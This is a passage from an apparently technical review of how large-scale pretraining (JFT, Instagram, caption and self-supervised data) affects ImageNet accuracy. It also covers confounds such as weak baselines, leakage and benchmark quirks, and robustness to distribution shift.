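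Dosovitskiy and colleagues also pretrained on random subsets of JFT with 9, 30 and 90 million images. This is a cleaner test of quantity, because the images and labels come from the same source. They evaluated each network with a linear probe trained on a few ImageNet images per class. ViT-B/32 did much worse than a ResNet-50 that used similar compute when both were pretrained on 9 million images, but better with 90 million or more. They added no extra protection against overfitting on the small subsets, which probably hurt the transformers more, so the exact dataset size at which ViT overtakes ResNet depends on the training recipe.

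The largest ViT reached 88.55% on ImageNet at higher image resolution. Pretraining it took about a quarter of the computation that Kolesnikov and colleagues had used for their 87.5%. *CoAtNet* (2021) showed that a better design could substitute for much of the data. It reports 88.56% from a network that combines convolution with attention, the transformer's way of exchanging information between patches, after pretraining on the public ImageNet-21k, which is 1/23 the size of JFT-300M.

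### Three and four billion images

Zhai and colleagues trained transformers with 5 million to 2 billion parameters on up to 3 billion images. The largest, ViT-G/14, reached 90.45% on ImageNet after fine-tuning, a record at the time. It reached 84.86% with a linear probe and ten labelled images per class, and 69.52% with one image per class.

ViT-G's few-shot results are impressive, but the model had probably already learned many of ImageNet's categories from JFT-3B, a larger version of a dataset that covered most of them. The ten images per class would then have served mainly to match those categories to ImageNet's labels. A few-shot test on categories missing from JFT would better measure how well the model learns new ones.

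ViT-G's ImageNet record was a smaller advance than it looked. The model beat ViT-H by 1.9 points on the original labels but by only 0.1 on the ReaL labels, which suggests that ImageNet could no longer measure much further improvement.

To separate the effect of the new dataset from that of larger networks, Zhai and colleagues replaced JFT-300M with JFT-3B and changed nothing else. ImageNet accuracy rose by about 1 percentage point for small and large networks alike. The gain appeared before training had completed one pass through JFT-300M, when no network had seen an image twice, so less repetition cannot explain all of it. JFT-3B may have better images or labels, but outsiders cannot check this.

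They also found that a strong penalty on large weights in the last layer made the network worse at predicting JFT's labels but better at learning ImageNet from few examples. Performance on the pretraining task is thus an imperfect proxy for performance on later tasks.

Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, tested what many researchers then believed, that convolutional networks could not make use of such large datasets. They trained NFNets, purely convolutional networks from 2021, on JFT-4B after removing near-copies of ImageNet images. The networks varied in depth and width, and training ran for between a quarter of a pass and eight passes through the data. The best network used about 110,000 core-hours on Google's TPU chips and reached 90.4% on ImageNet after fine-tuning. They estimated that a transformer that scored 90.2% would need 120,000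 core-hours on the same chips, and ViT-G 280,000.

These differences in accuracy are within the sampling margin of about 0.26 points, so the three networks are effectively tied. Smith and colleagues conclude that computation and data matter more than the choice between two sensible designs. Their result makes it unlikely that the earlier gains from JFT were specific to transformers. However, they took the transformers' scores from other teams, and it is hard to tell whether the two designs were tuned equally.

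Further growth brought smaller improvements. *Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2021) reports 90.35% ImageNet accuracy from a network with 14.7 billion parameters, pretrained on JFT-3B. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) describes the largest of these networks, ViT-22B, which was pretrained on about 4 billion JFT images. With frozen features it reached 89.5%, only 0.3 points more than a network with less than a fifth as many parameters.

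### How large the pretraining effect is

The gain in ImageNet accuracy from pretraining ranged from 1.7 points for the ResNet-101 of Sun and colleagues to 10.6 for ViT-L/16, with 6.2 for the largest Big Transfer network. These figures count networks pretrained only on ImageNet as trained from scratch, because they saw no other images.

The largest of these effects reflects the weakness of the baseline as much as the benefit of JFT. ViT-L/16 is a poor choice for training on ImageNet alone, where a network with fewer than a third as many parameters beats it. Siméoni and colleagues note that matching the original ViT without JFT took other researchers substantial effort, so the first from-scratch scores understated what the design could do.

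The NFNets offer a fairer comparison. The best published NFNet without extra data scored 86.8%, so pretraining on JFT-4B added 3.6 points. The two networks differ in size, but each is about the best that could be trained on its data, so the comparison reflects the choice a developer faces.

### Why data, network and training time grow together

A network can perform poorly because it is too small, has too few training examples, or was not trained for long enough. Fixing one of these problems helps little if another still limits performance.

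A small network has too few weights to represent all the distinctions in a large dataset. The smallest transformer that Zhai and colleagues examined in detail, with about 5.5 million parameters, did equally well whatever the size of its pretraining set. Fitting thousands of JFT classes that the downstream task never uses may even leave such a network with less capacity for the distinctions the task needs. This could explain why ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32 sometimes lost accuracy when pretrained on JFT.

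A large network, by contrast, can memorise a small dataset without learning anything that carries over to new photographs. One of 1,000 labels carries about 10 bits of information (log₂ 1,000), so ImageNet's 1.28 million training labels amount to about 13 million bits, while ViT-L has 307 million weights. JFT-300M's 375 million labels amount to as much as 5.3 billion bits, or about 17 per weight. Memorising them is much harder, so the network can reduce its errors more easily by learning features that work for many images. This is a rough count, since the images also constrain what a network learns, but it fits the results. When pretrained on 30 million JFT images, ViT-L/16 had an error of 27% with ten ImageNet images per class, however long Zhai and colleagues trained it. Pretraining on larger subsets reduced the error to 19%.

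Training time has to grow as well, because a larger dataset takes longer to go through and a larger network has more parameters to adjust. Smith and colleagues found a simple rule for using more compute, which is to increase the size of the network and the number of passes through the data at the same rate. Larger networks also learn more from each image. Zhai and colleagues calculate that their smallest transformer needed to see nearly 100 times as many images as ViT-L/16 to match it with ten examples per class, or about 20 times as many when they fine-tuned both.

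An experiment that increases only the data can therefore show none of the benefit of more data. When researchers increase everything at once, they can see a large benefit, but they can't attribute it to data alone.

### What the extra images change inside a network

A network's final score does not show which of its layers improved. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, compared transformers layer by layer. Their measure shows how far two networks represent the same pairs of images as similar, and it equals 1 when the two patterns of similarity match except for scale.

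Raghu et al. (2021) pretrained vision transformers on subsets of JFT-300M and compared their internal representations with those of a model trained on the full dataset. The early layers' representations were already very similar with 3% of the data, about 9 million images. The later layers needed far more data, especially in the larger network.

They then trained linear probes on successive layers of ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14, using ten ImageNet images per class. The networks pretrained on JFT scored much higher than those pretrained only on ImageNet, by about 30 points even for features from the middle layers. Pretraining on JFT therefore improved the features well before the last few layers, where a network turns them into class names.

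The 30-point gap is striking because the ImageNet-only networks had already trained on every ImageNet label. But both are large networks of a kind that learns badly from ImageNet alone, so the gap overstates what JFT would add to a network better suited to training on ImageNet. JFT's benefit to ViT-B/32 was limited.

The behaviour of the early layers may be part of the explanation. In transformers pretrained on JFT, some parts of these layers concentrate on nearby patches, much as a convolutional network does by design. The early layers of transformers trained only on ImageNet do not learn to do this. Raghu and colleagues suggest that using local detail early on is important for good performance, and that a transformer needs a large dataset to learn to do so.

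### Captions and unlabelled images

In 2018 a team at Facebook pretrained networks on 3.5 billion Instagram images, using hashtags as labels. Kolesnikov and colleagues got better ImageNet results from the much smaller JFT-300M, with a different network and training recipe, so the number of images alone did not determine ImageNet accuracy.

Many of the leading general-purpose image models of 2025 and 2026 learn from captions, and most no longer learn from a list of classes. In caption training, an image network and a text network process a batch of pictures and captions, and training pulls each picture's features towards those of its own caption and away from those of the other captions. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) gives the size of CLIP's training set as about 400 million picture-caption pairs. OpenCLIP repeated the approach on LAION, which outsiders can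 inspect, unlike JFT. SigLIP 2 and Meta's Perception Encoder each trained on more than 40 billion pairs, counting repeats.

Other models learn from images alone, through self-supervised learning. To train DINOv2 and DINOv3, Meta gave two copies of a network different crops of the same photograph and trained one copy to match the other's output. Meta also hid some patches and trained the network to predict the missing features.

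Siméoni and colleagues compared many of these models on ImageNet with linear probes. The two JFT rows come from Djolonga and colleagues, who used a different procedure and smaller images.

| Model | Pretraining | ImageNet (%) | ReaL labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-22B | JFT, class labels | 89.5 | 90.9 |
| ViT-G | JFT, class labels | 89.0 | 90.6 |
| Perception Encoder | Captions | 89.3 | 90.4 |
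| SigLIP 2 | Captions | 89.1 | 90.5 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 88.4 | 90.4 |
| EVA-CLIP (18 billion parameters) | Captions | 87.9 | 89.5 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 87.3 | 89.9 |
| Web-DINO | Images alone | 85.9 | 88.6 |

The best networks trained on class labels, on captions and on images alone score within about a point of each other on ImageNet, and within half a point on the ReaL labels. Larger images usually raise accuracy, so the JFT networks might do slightly better under the newer procedure. Either way, Google's private labels no longer give a clear advantage on ImageNet.

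### Choosing the images

The bottom of the table shows that a large number of images is not enough. Web-DINO has 7 billion parameters, about as many as DINOv3, but was trained on web images that were not carefully selected. It scores 2.5 points lower than DINOv3, though the two training recipes also differ.

Siméoni and colleagues started from about 17 billion images in public Instagram posts. They grouped the images by visual similarity and sampled evenly across the groups, which left 1,689 million. They added images that closely resemble those in selected existing datasets, along with several public datasets, including ImageNet and ImageNet-21k. One training batch in ten consisted entirely of ImageNet's training photographs, without their labels.

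In a shorter test run, pretraining on unselected images gave 84.8% accuracy on ImageNet. Sampling evenly across groups gave 85.4%, choosing images that resemble existing datasets gave 86.7%, and the full mixture gave 87.2%. On a large set of plant and animal species, the same four approaches gave 70.1%, 81.3%, 86.0% and 87.0%, so selection helped far more there than on ImageNet. But choosing images by resemblance barely helped on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in unusual positions, where it gave 70.7% against 70.3% for the unselected images.

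Developers still use this recipe. *Efficient Universal Perception Encoder* (2026) describes smaller models trained on the DINOv3 data, again with ImageNet in 10% of the batches. Others select images even more strictly. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) describes LingBot-Vision, a model with about 1.1 billion parameters. Its training set was 161 million images picked from 2 billion, and DINOv3 used roughly ten times as many.

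According to *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026), Meta also started DINOv2's training set with public collections, ImageNet-21k and a set of landmark photographs, then added web images that looked similar. Such models never see ImageNet's labels in pretraining, but their developers chose many of the images because they resembled those in a benchmark, or took them directly from one. Some of the models' accuracy on ImageNet may therefore come from familiarity with similar photographs, and this advantage would shrink on a task whose images the developers did not have in mind when they collected the data.

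## What does a gain from pretraining say about generalisation?

Networks pretrained on JFT score several points higher on ImageNet than networks trained on ImageNet alone. The higher scores partly reflect a general ability to recognise objects rather than a fit to the benchmark, but this interpretation depends on assumptions that are easy to miss.

### The argument

As a formula, the pretraining effect of a dataset P on a task T is

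effect(P, T) = accuracy on T after pretraining on P and fine-tuning on T − accuracy on T after training on T from scratch

with the same architecture on both sides. For ViT-L/16, with JFT-300M as P and ImageNet as T, the effect was 10.6 points.

The argument from a positive effect to generalisation has five steps.

1. Google gathered and labelled JFT's images by a different process from the one that produced ImageNet.
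2. Pretraining on JFT therefore cannot teach a network habits that belong only to ImageNet, such as calling a photograph of a whole desk "desktop computer".
3. Pretraining on JFT raises accuracy on ImageNet's validation images.
4. Whatever the network learned from JFT that raised the score must therefore hold in both collections.
5. A pattern that holds in two separately gathered collections probably holds in others too.

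If the two scores are a fair comparison, the argument is close to a proof up to step 4. Extending it to other collections is a guess, and its strength depends on how different JFT and ImageNet are. Both consist of web photographs, and JFT has labels for most of ImageNet's classes. A network could learn from either one what a whippet looks like, but it could also learn to expect the whippet in the middle of the frame. So the argument supports generalisation from one large set of web photographs to another, but gives much less support for generalisation to X-rays.

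*Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition* (2014) found that pretraining a network for longer on ImageNet improved its results on other datasets. The paper tested whether longer pretraining would make the network fit ImageNet's peculiarities and do worse elsewhere. The features reached about 90% of their final performance on PASCAL VOC images after roughly ten passes through ImageNet, and then kept improving slowly.

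### What a gain implies about each kind of overfitting

A gain in validation accuracy from pretraining is good evidence against training-set overfitting. Unless the pretraining data contains copies of the validation images, those images are new to both networks, so the pretrained network must be better at classifying new photographs like those in ImageNet. The gain does not show whether the extra images or the extra training caused it.

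The evidence on test-set overfitting is more mixed. The pretrained model and the baseline are scored on the same validation images, so any inflation their scores share cancels out in the comparison. But a team that tries a hundred ways of pretraining and only one baseline can inflate the pretrained score more, which exaggerates the gain. Some teams avoid this by tuning on other images. Dosovitskiy and colleagues, for example, held out 1% of ImageNet's training images to choose their fine-tuning settings.

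*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) compared 78 networks trained from scratch on ImageNet with 55 that were pretrained and then fine-tuned on it. The pretrained networks followed nearly the same trend as the others from ImageNet accuracy to accuracy on ImageNet-V2, a set of new Flickr photographs, and none beat that trend by more than 1.80 points. Gains from pretraining therefore carry over to new photographs about as well as other gains do. If the gains from pretraining had come from tuning on the validation set, the pretrained networks should have fallen below the trend.

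A gain from pretraining cannot rule out benchmark-specific fitting. Pretraining on JFT does not teach a network ImageNet's quirks, but the network can pick them up when it is fine-tuned on 1.28 million ImageNet photographs. Noisy Student tended to predict "desktop computer" even though it had also trained on 300 million unlabelled JFT images.

### Other explanations for a gain

At least four other things can produce a positive effect, and each predicts something that real generalisation does not.

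| Explanation | How it raises the score | What would distinguish it from generalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked test images | The pretraining set contains copies of validation images | The gain shrinks after someone removes the copies, or on photographs taken after the pretraining set was complete |
| Pretraining images that resemble ImageNet | The network has already practised on ImageNet's classes and style | The gain shrinks on tasks with other classes and other kinds of image |
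| A badly trained baseline | The network trained from scratch had a poor recipe or too little time | The gain shrinks when someone trains the baseline properly |
| Quirks relearned in fine-tuning | The pretrained network picks up ImageNet's habits more fully | The gain is large on images with wrong labels and small on the corrected labels |

Mahajan, Girshick and colleagues (2018) at Facebook tested the effect of matching pretraining data to the benchmark in *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining*. They pretrained the same network on nearly a billion Instagram photographs, using as labels either about 1,500 hashtags that matched ImageNet's 1,000 classes or about 17,000 that covered far more. The matched set gave the better ImageNet score, 84.2%, which was 4.6 points above the same network trained on ImageNet alone. The broad set scored higher on a version of ImageNet with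 9,000 classes, on bird species and on scenes. Choosing data to match the benchmark therefore raised the benchmark score at the expense of other tasks, and a comparison by ImageNet accuracy alone would have favoured the narrower set.

An invented example shows how one gain can have several causes. Suppose a bird benchmark has 1,000 test photographs. Of these, 100 have a wrong label that repeats a mistake in the training set, and 20 of the correctly labelled ones also appear in the pretraining data. The table shows how many of the 1,000 labels each network matches.

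| Invented test photographs | Number | From scratch | From scratch, better recipe | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label, not in the pretraining data | 880 | 706 | 736 | 770 |
| Correct label, also in the pretraining data | 20 | 14 | 14 | 20 |
| Wrong label | 100 | 60 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 1,000 | 780 | 810 | 860 |

Pretraining appears to add 8 points. A better recipe for the baseline accounts for 3 of them, leaked photographs for up to 0.6 and repeated labelling mistakes for 1. That leaves at least 3.4 points of better recognition on new, correctly labelled photographs. Testing whether this gain extends to birds from another continent would require photographs from that continent.

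### The baseline problem

Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021), in *ResNet strikes back*, write a model's accuracy as

accuracy = f(A, T, N)

where A is the architecture, T the training recipe and N the noise, which includes the luck of picking the best of many attempts. A pretraining effect is meant to hold everything except the pretraining fixed, but researchers often take the baseline from an older paper with a weaker recipe. Published results for the same ResNet-50 ranged from 75.2% to 79.5%. Wightman and colleagues reached 80.4% by changing only the recipe, with 600 passes through ImageNet, stronger alterations to the images and a different training objective. That is higher than the 79.2% that Sun and colleagues had reported in 2017 for the larger ResNet-101 pretrained on JFT.

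The baseline problem is even larger for vision transformers, because the first training recipes suited them badly. The table compares results for two of these models. The JFT networks used 384-pixel images in fine-tuning, while the networks trained with newer recipes used 224-pixel images, so the table probably overstates JFT's advantage over the newer recipes.

| Training | ViT-L/16 (%) | ViT-H/14 (%) |
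|---|---|---|
| ImageNet labels only, recipe of 2020 | 76.5 | – |
| ImageNet labels only, recipe of 2021 | 82.6 | 83.1 |
| ImageNet labels only, recipe of 2022 | – | 85.2 |
| ImageNet's own images with patches hidden, then its labels | 85.9 | 86.9 |
| JFT-300M, then ImageNet labels | 87.1 | 88.0 |

The 2021 results come from *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues), and the 2022 result comes from *DeiT III* (Touvron, Cord and Jégou). For ViT-L/16, the better training recipe alone reduces the gain from pretraining on JFT from 10.6 points to 4.5.

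The row with hidden patches matters most for the argument because the pretraining used only photographs that the baseline had also seen. He, Chen and colleagues hid 75% of the patches in each ImageNet training photograph, trained the network to fill in the missing pixels, and then fine-tuned it on the labels. This raised ViT-L/16's accuracy by 3.3 points. A gain from pretraining therefore doesn't require two data sources with something in common. The gain also carried over to object detection, where a detector built on a ViT-L pretrained this way scored 53.3 on COCO, compared with 49.3 for one built on a network trained with ImageNet's labels.

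Dosovitskiy and colleagues found a hint of this in 2020. Pretraining ViT-B/16 to predict the colours of hidden patches in JFT images raised its ImageNet accuracy by 2 points, and pretraining on ImageNet's images instead gave similar gains.

A better estimate of what outside data contribute would compare the pretrained model's score with the best score achievable by any method on ImageNet's images alone. For ViT-L/16, this reduces JFT's gain from 10.6 points to about 1.2. That may understate the gain, because the JFT recipe dates from 2020 and pretraining on large datasets has also improved since then. The 3.6-point gap between the best NFNets with and without JFT-4B suggests that outside data still help when both models are well trained.

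### Quirks relearned in fine-tuning

Cohen-Wang and colleagues prove a result for a simple case that shows why pretraining leaves a benchmark's quirks in place. They consider a linear classifier with weights w that starts from initial weights w_init, which are either random or the product of pretraining. The fine-tuning examples all lie in a subspace W, which means that there are some ways in which they never vary. For example, every photograph might be from daytime. Gradient descent, the standard training method, then ends at

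ŵ = w* + proj(w_init)

where w* depends only on the fine-tuning data, and proj(w_init) is the part of the initial weights perpendicular to W. Pretraining therefore affects how the classifier treats night-time photographs, about which the fine-tuning data contain no information. Wherever the fine-tuning data do vary, they alone determine the answer. If they consistently pair desks with the label "desktop computer", the classifier learns that pairing wherever it started.

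Real networks are not linear, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues also ran experiments. They tinted ImageNet's photographs so that the colour gave away the class during training but not in the test. Pretrained transformers lost about as much accuracy as transformers trained from scratch would if they had the same accuracy on tinted images. The researchers found the same with a collection of celebrity portraits in which 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men. A version of CLIP fine-tuned on the whole collection did little better on its worst group than networks trained from scratch. Fine-tuning on just 64 pictures did much better. The researchers had paired each face in this set with a copy edited to have the opposite hair colour, so that only hair could predict the label.

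*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) tests networks on combinations of features that were absent from the data used to train the final classifier. Pretrained networks handled these combinations better than a ResNet-50 trained from scratch, but all of them improved when the training data contained more varied combinations.

The Instagram experiments give some idea of how much of a real ImageNet gain comes from relearning the dataset's quirks. Mahajan and colleagues showed each of a network's apparent mistakes to five people and counted it as correct if at least four accepted it. The network trained only on ImageNet then scored 87.5%, and one pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images scored 90.4%. By this measure, pretraining still removed about 23% of the errors, so most of the gain was probably better recognition. As in the review by Vasudevan and colleagues,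 however, nobody checked the answers that matched the labels, so an answer that matched a wrong label still counted as correct.

### Why networks underfit hundreds of millions of images

A network underfits when its error on the training images is still high and a larger network or more training would reduce it. Networks pretrained on JFT usually underfit. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained their transformers for 7 or 14 passes through JFT-300M, compared with 300 passes through ImageNet. Mahajan and colleagues made only about two passes through their 3.5 billion images.

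A network pretrained on JFT adjusts its weights for 300 million other photographs before it sees the same one again. By then, a slight change that helped only with that photograph will mostly have been overwritten, so the changes that last are those that reduce the error on many images. Two results fit this account. Training ViT-L/16 for 14 passes instead of 7 raised its ImageNet accuracy from 86.3% to 87.1%, so it had not learned all it could from JFT in 7. Mahajan and colleagues found that larger networks gained more from each increase in data, and concluded that the networks of the time were prone to underfitting.

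Overfitting JFT as a whole is therefore very unlikely. But a network can underfit on average and still memorise a photograph that appears in the data hundreds of times. Underfitting JFT also doesn't prevent overfitting during fine-tuning, when the network sees a much smaller set. Dosovitskiy and colleagues fine-tuned for 20,000 steps of 512 images, or about eight passes through ImageNet. That gives the network less opportunity to memorise images than 300 passes would, but plenty to learn how the labels work.

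The amount of training also confounds the comparison. Seven passes through JFT-300M amount to 2.1 billion images, counting repeats, and 300 passes through ImageNet amount to 0.4 billion. The pretrained network therefore had more than five times as much training as its baseline, as well as more varied data.

### Fresh images and reused images

If large pretrained networks underfit, ideas about overfitting may be the wrong tools for explaining why they do well on new images. Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020), in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, offer another way to think about it. The textbook approach splits test error into training error and the gap between the two. That is little help for a modern network that classifies every training image correctly, since its training error is zero and the gap is simply the test error. Nakkiran and colleagues split it differently:

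test error(f) = test error(g) + [test error(f) − test error(g)]

Here f is a network trained for some number of steps on a limited dataset, so the same images are used repeatedly. The network g has the same design and is trained for the same number of steps, but every step uses new images. The error of g is the online-learning error, which measures how quickly a network learns from an endless supply of new images. The part in brackets is the bootstrap error, the error added by reusing images. The name comes from the bootstrap in statistics, which draws repeatedly from one sample as though each draw were new.

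They claim that the bootstrap error is small in realistic image classification until the network has fitted about 99% of its training images. Testing this takes far more images than CIFAR-10 has, because 100 passes through its 50,000 training images correspond to 5 million fresh ones. They therefore built a dataset called CIFAR-5m by generating 6 million synthetic images with a model trained on CIFAR-10 and labelling them with a Big Transfer network that is 98.5% accurate on the real images. They trained some networks on 50,000 of the synthetic images for 100 passes, and identical networks on 5 million of them for a single pass.

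The two kinds of training ended with similar test error, although one used 100 times as many distinct images. This held for a convolutional network, a transformer and a plain network with no built-in knowledge of images. It also held for 500 randomly chosen convolutional designs, whose two test errors were often within 3 points. A comparison on real photographs, where networks had to tell ImageNet's hunting dogs from its birds, gave a similar result.

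Researchers fine-tuned Image GPT, a transformer that had learned to generate ImageNet pictures, on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images. One run started from a copy saved early in pretraining, after 131,000 steps, and the other from the finished model, after a million. The finished model did better on the test images. It also learned faster when the researchers gave it fresh images instead of the same 2,000. Pretraining on ImageNet had the same two effects on a Vision Transformer and even on a plain network that reached only 21% accuracy on ImageNet.

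This supports the view that pretraining improves generalisation by making a network learn the task faster. Memorising training images cannot help a network that never sees an image twice, so faster learning must come from features that work on new images. But the new images in these experiments come from the same source as the test images and share their labelling habits, so a network that learned ImageNet's quirks quickly would also look like a fast learner. The framework therefore addresses overfitting to the training set, but does not address fitting to the benchmark's quirks.

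Nakkiran and colleagues report other limits. The bootstrap error grows when the training set is small or when training does not include randomly altered copies of the images. It can be large even in simple problems, such as their example of a linear model with 1,000 inputs that learns a linear relationship from 20 examples, where the version with fresh data does much better. The match also depends on the measure. They use soft error, which is one minus the probability that the network gives to the correct label, whereas the standard training loss diverges widely between the two worlds. They have no theory of why the bootstrap error is usually small. CIFAR-5m is also an imperfect stand-in for photographs, because a ResNet-18 trained on 50,000 of its images misclassifies 11% of real CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 5% for one trained on CIFAR-10's own training images.

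### Does pretraining change where training ends?

Faster learning matters less if a network trained from scratch eventually reaches the same accuracy. He, Girshick and Dollár (2018) showed in *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* that this can happen. They trained object detectors on COCO's 118,000 training images, with and without ImageNet pretraining, for up to three times as long as usual. Their only other change was to how the network rescales its internal signals, because the standard method works badly with the small batches that detectors need. The table shows average precision for a detector built on ResNet-50.

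| Training steps on COCO | From scratch | With ImageNet pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 180,000 | 36.8 | 40.3 |
| 270,000 | 39.5 | 40.8 |
| 360,000 | 40.6 | 40.9 |
| 450,000 | 40.7 | 40.9 |
| 540,000 | 41.3 | 41.1 |

Pretraining appears to add 3.5 points with the usual 180,000 training steps, but it adds nothing with three times as many. He, Girshick and Dollár argue that the longer schedule is the fairer comparison, since ImageNet pretraining already involves about 100 passes through more than a million images. Counting repeats, even the longest run from scratch processed only about 8.5 million images, while pretraining and fine-tuning together processed roughly 130 million.

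The benefit of pretraining depended on how much target data there was. With 10,000 COCO images, the detectors scored 25.9 from scratch and 26.0 with pretraining. With 3,500 images the scores were 9.3 and 16.0, and with 1,000 they were 3.5 and 9.9. Tuning the settings for the network trained from scratch on 1,000 images raised its score only to 5.4. On PASCAL VOC, which has 15,000 training images but fewer objects per image than COCO, the network trained from scratch also failed to catch up, scoring 77.6 against 82.7 with pretraining.

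These findings are consistent with the Deep Bootstrap framework if a network stops improving once it can learn nothing more from its training images. A network can keep learning from COCO's 118,000 images for a long time, so one that learns slowly at first catches up. With 1,000 images, the network trained from scratch reduced its training loss as far as the pretrained one did, but it had fitted those images before it learned to detect objects in new ones. When data are scarce, how fast a network learns determines how well it finally performs on new images. For a large transformer, ImageNet is probably between these cases, which would explain why better training recipes have reduced the effect of pretraining without removing it.

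Zoph, Ghiasi and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Pre-training and Self-training*, trained each COCO detector until it stopped improving and varied how heavily they altered the training images. ImageNet pretraining raised the score by 0.3 points with the mildest alterations but lowered it by 1.0 with the strongest. When they used only a fifth of COCO's labelled images, pretraining added 2.6 points.

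A detector trained on COCO then drew boxes on the same ImageNet photographs, and a new detector learned from both sets. This raised the score by 1.3 points in the same setting where pretraining had lowered it by 1.0. The ImageNet photographs therefore contained something useful for COCO that pretraining on their class labels did not pass on. A positive pretraining effect is evidence that two sources have something in common, but a zero or negative effect is only weak evidence that they do not.

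Two networks with similar scores can also differ internally. *Understanding the Effects of Pre-Training for Object Detectors via Eigenspectrum* (2019) compares a detector trained from scratch, which reached an average precision of 39.0, with a pretrained one that reached 38.9 in a third of the training time. The two detectors used different numbers of independent features in each layer. When the pretrained detector was also trained on the longer schedule, it reached 40.3.

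Later experiments have found that pretraining sometimes only speeds up training and sometimes also improves final accuracy. In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025), a sequence model pretrained on the output of random computer programs and then fine-tuned on real text reached about the same final performance as a model that started from random weights, but needed about a million fewer training examples to get there. In *Camera trap classification with deep learning under ground truth uncertainty* (2026), ImageNet pretraining made classifiers of wildlife photographs more accurate as well as faster to train. Further pretraining on Snapshot Serengeti, a large collection of such photographs, shortened fine-tuning again but did not improve accuracy further.

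For images of single cells, *Pretraining and Distillation Matter More Than Architecture Family for Label-Free Single-Cell Classification* (2026) reports that pretraining still helped when the networks trained from scratch had a longer schedule. EfficientNet-B5 reached 88.0% from scratch and 91.4% with pretraining, and results varied by only 0.1 to 0.2 points across three runs. The much smaller EfficientNet-B0 reached 90.0% with pretraining, so comparing it with the B5 trained from scratch would have ranked the two designs wrongly. However, only the schedule was adjusted for training from scratch, and the other settings were the same for both.

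A pretrained network can fit its training data faster without generalising better. *Language-Pretraining-Induced Bias* (2026) compares two copies of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, trained to classify the small photographs in CIFAR-100. One copy was pretrained on text and the other started from random weights. The pretrained copy fitted the images faster, and leaked test photographs cannot explain this because its pretraining data contained no photographs. But it also fitted them faster, and reached a much higher training accuracy, when the researchers replaced every label with a random one. Random labels contain no pattern that could carry over to new images, so in that case pretraining had only made the network better at memorising.

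## Do the gains hold on images unlike the benchmark?

If pretraining improves a network's general ability to recognise objects, its gains should hold when the kind of picture changes. Researchers call such a change a distribution shift and have built test sets to measure its effect. Most reuse ImageNet's classes, so an ImageNet classifier can be evaluated on them without retraining.

| Test set | What it contains |
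|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 unaltered photographs from 200 classes, all of which a ResNet-50 got wrong |
| ImageNet-C | The validation photographs with added blur, noise, fog and other damage, at five strengths |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of 200 classes |
| ImageNet-Sketch | About 50,000 black-and-white drawings of all 1,000 classes |
| ObjectNet | Photographs of objects in odd positions, from odd angles and against varied backgrounds, with 113 classes that ImageNet also has |
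| ImageNet-Vid and YouTube-BB | Video frames, which also show whether a network's answer holds from one frame to the next |

Researchers usually count ImageNet-V2 as a shifted set too, although Recht and colleagues meant it to match the original. Two 2026 papers on picture-and-caption models, *Finetune Like You Pretrain* and *Position Aware Layer Queries for Test Time Training in Vision Language Models*, still report results on most of these sets. Some of the sets have many wrong labels, which account for part of every model's loss of accuracy on them.

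### Accuracy beyond the line

Networks that do better on ImageNet also tend to do better on the shifted sets. A rise in shifted accuracy therefore does not show by itself that a network copes better with change. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separate the two with a measure they call effective robustness. They fit a curve β to the scores of ordinary networks trained on ImageNet, which gives the shifted accuracy to expect at each level of ImageNet accuracy. The effective robustness of a model f is the amount by which it beats that expectation:

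ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is accuracy on ImageNet and acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted set.

The line that Recht and colleagues fitted in 2019 can serve as a rough β for ImageNet-V2. It predicts about 68.6% accuracy on ImageNet-V2 for a network with 80% on ImageNet, and about 74.2% for one with 85%. Suppose pretraining raises a network's accuracy from 80% to 85% on ImageNet and from 68.6% to 77% on ImageNet-V2. The line predicts 5.6 points of the 8.4-point gain on ImageNet-V2, and the other 2.8 are effective robustness. If the network had reached only 74.2% on ImageNet-V2, it would have improved on both sets, but its effective robustness would still be zero.

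A straight line cannot be right everywhere. The 2019 line gives a perfect network 90.8% on ImageNet-V2, and gives any network below 18% a negative score. Taori and colleagues therefore fit the line to log odds, which amounts to

β(x) = expit(w · logit(x) + b)

where logit(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)), expit is its inverse, and w and b come from the fit. The curve explains nearly all the variation among 78 standard networks on ImageNet-V2, 95% of it on ObjectNet and 83% on the YouTube frames.

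### More data and fewer errors

Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2020) compared 39 image classifiers from 12 families in *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*. Some had trained on ImageNet alone, and others had also used ImageNet-21k, JFT or unlabelled video. They scored every model on 23 measures of robustness and fine-tuned it on the 19 tasks of VTAB.

They also pretrained their own versions of a 101-layer network, three times the usual width, on 1 million to 13 million images from ImageNet-21k for 112,000 to 1.12 million steps, then fine-tuned each version on ImageNet. The table shows the share of errors that each change removed, compared with the network that had the fewest images and the shortest training. Negative numbers mean more errors.

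| Shifted set | 13 million images, short training (%) | 1 million images, long training (%) | 13 million images, long training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 20.7 | 0.3 | 31.6 |
| ImageNet-C | 25.9 | 0.2 | 38.7 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 25.7 | −4.9 | 32.3 |
| ObjectNet | 16.7 | −3.7 | 25.4 |
| ImageNet-Vid | 25.9 | 1.7 | 36.6 |
| YouTube-BB | 14.3 | −3.0 | 16.8 |

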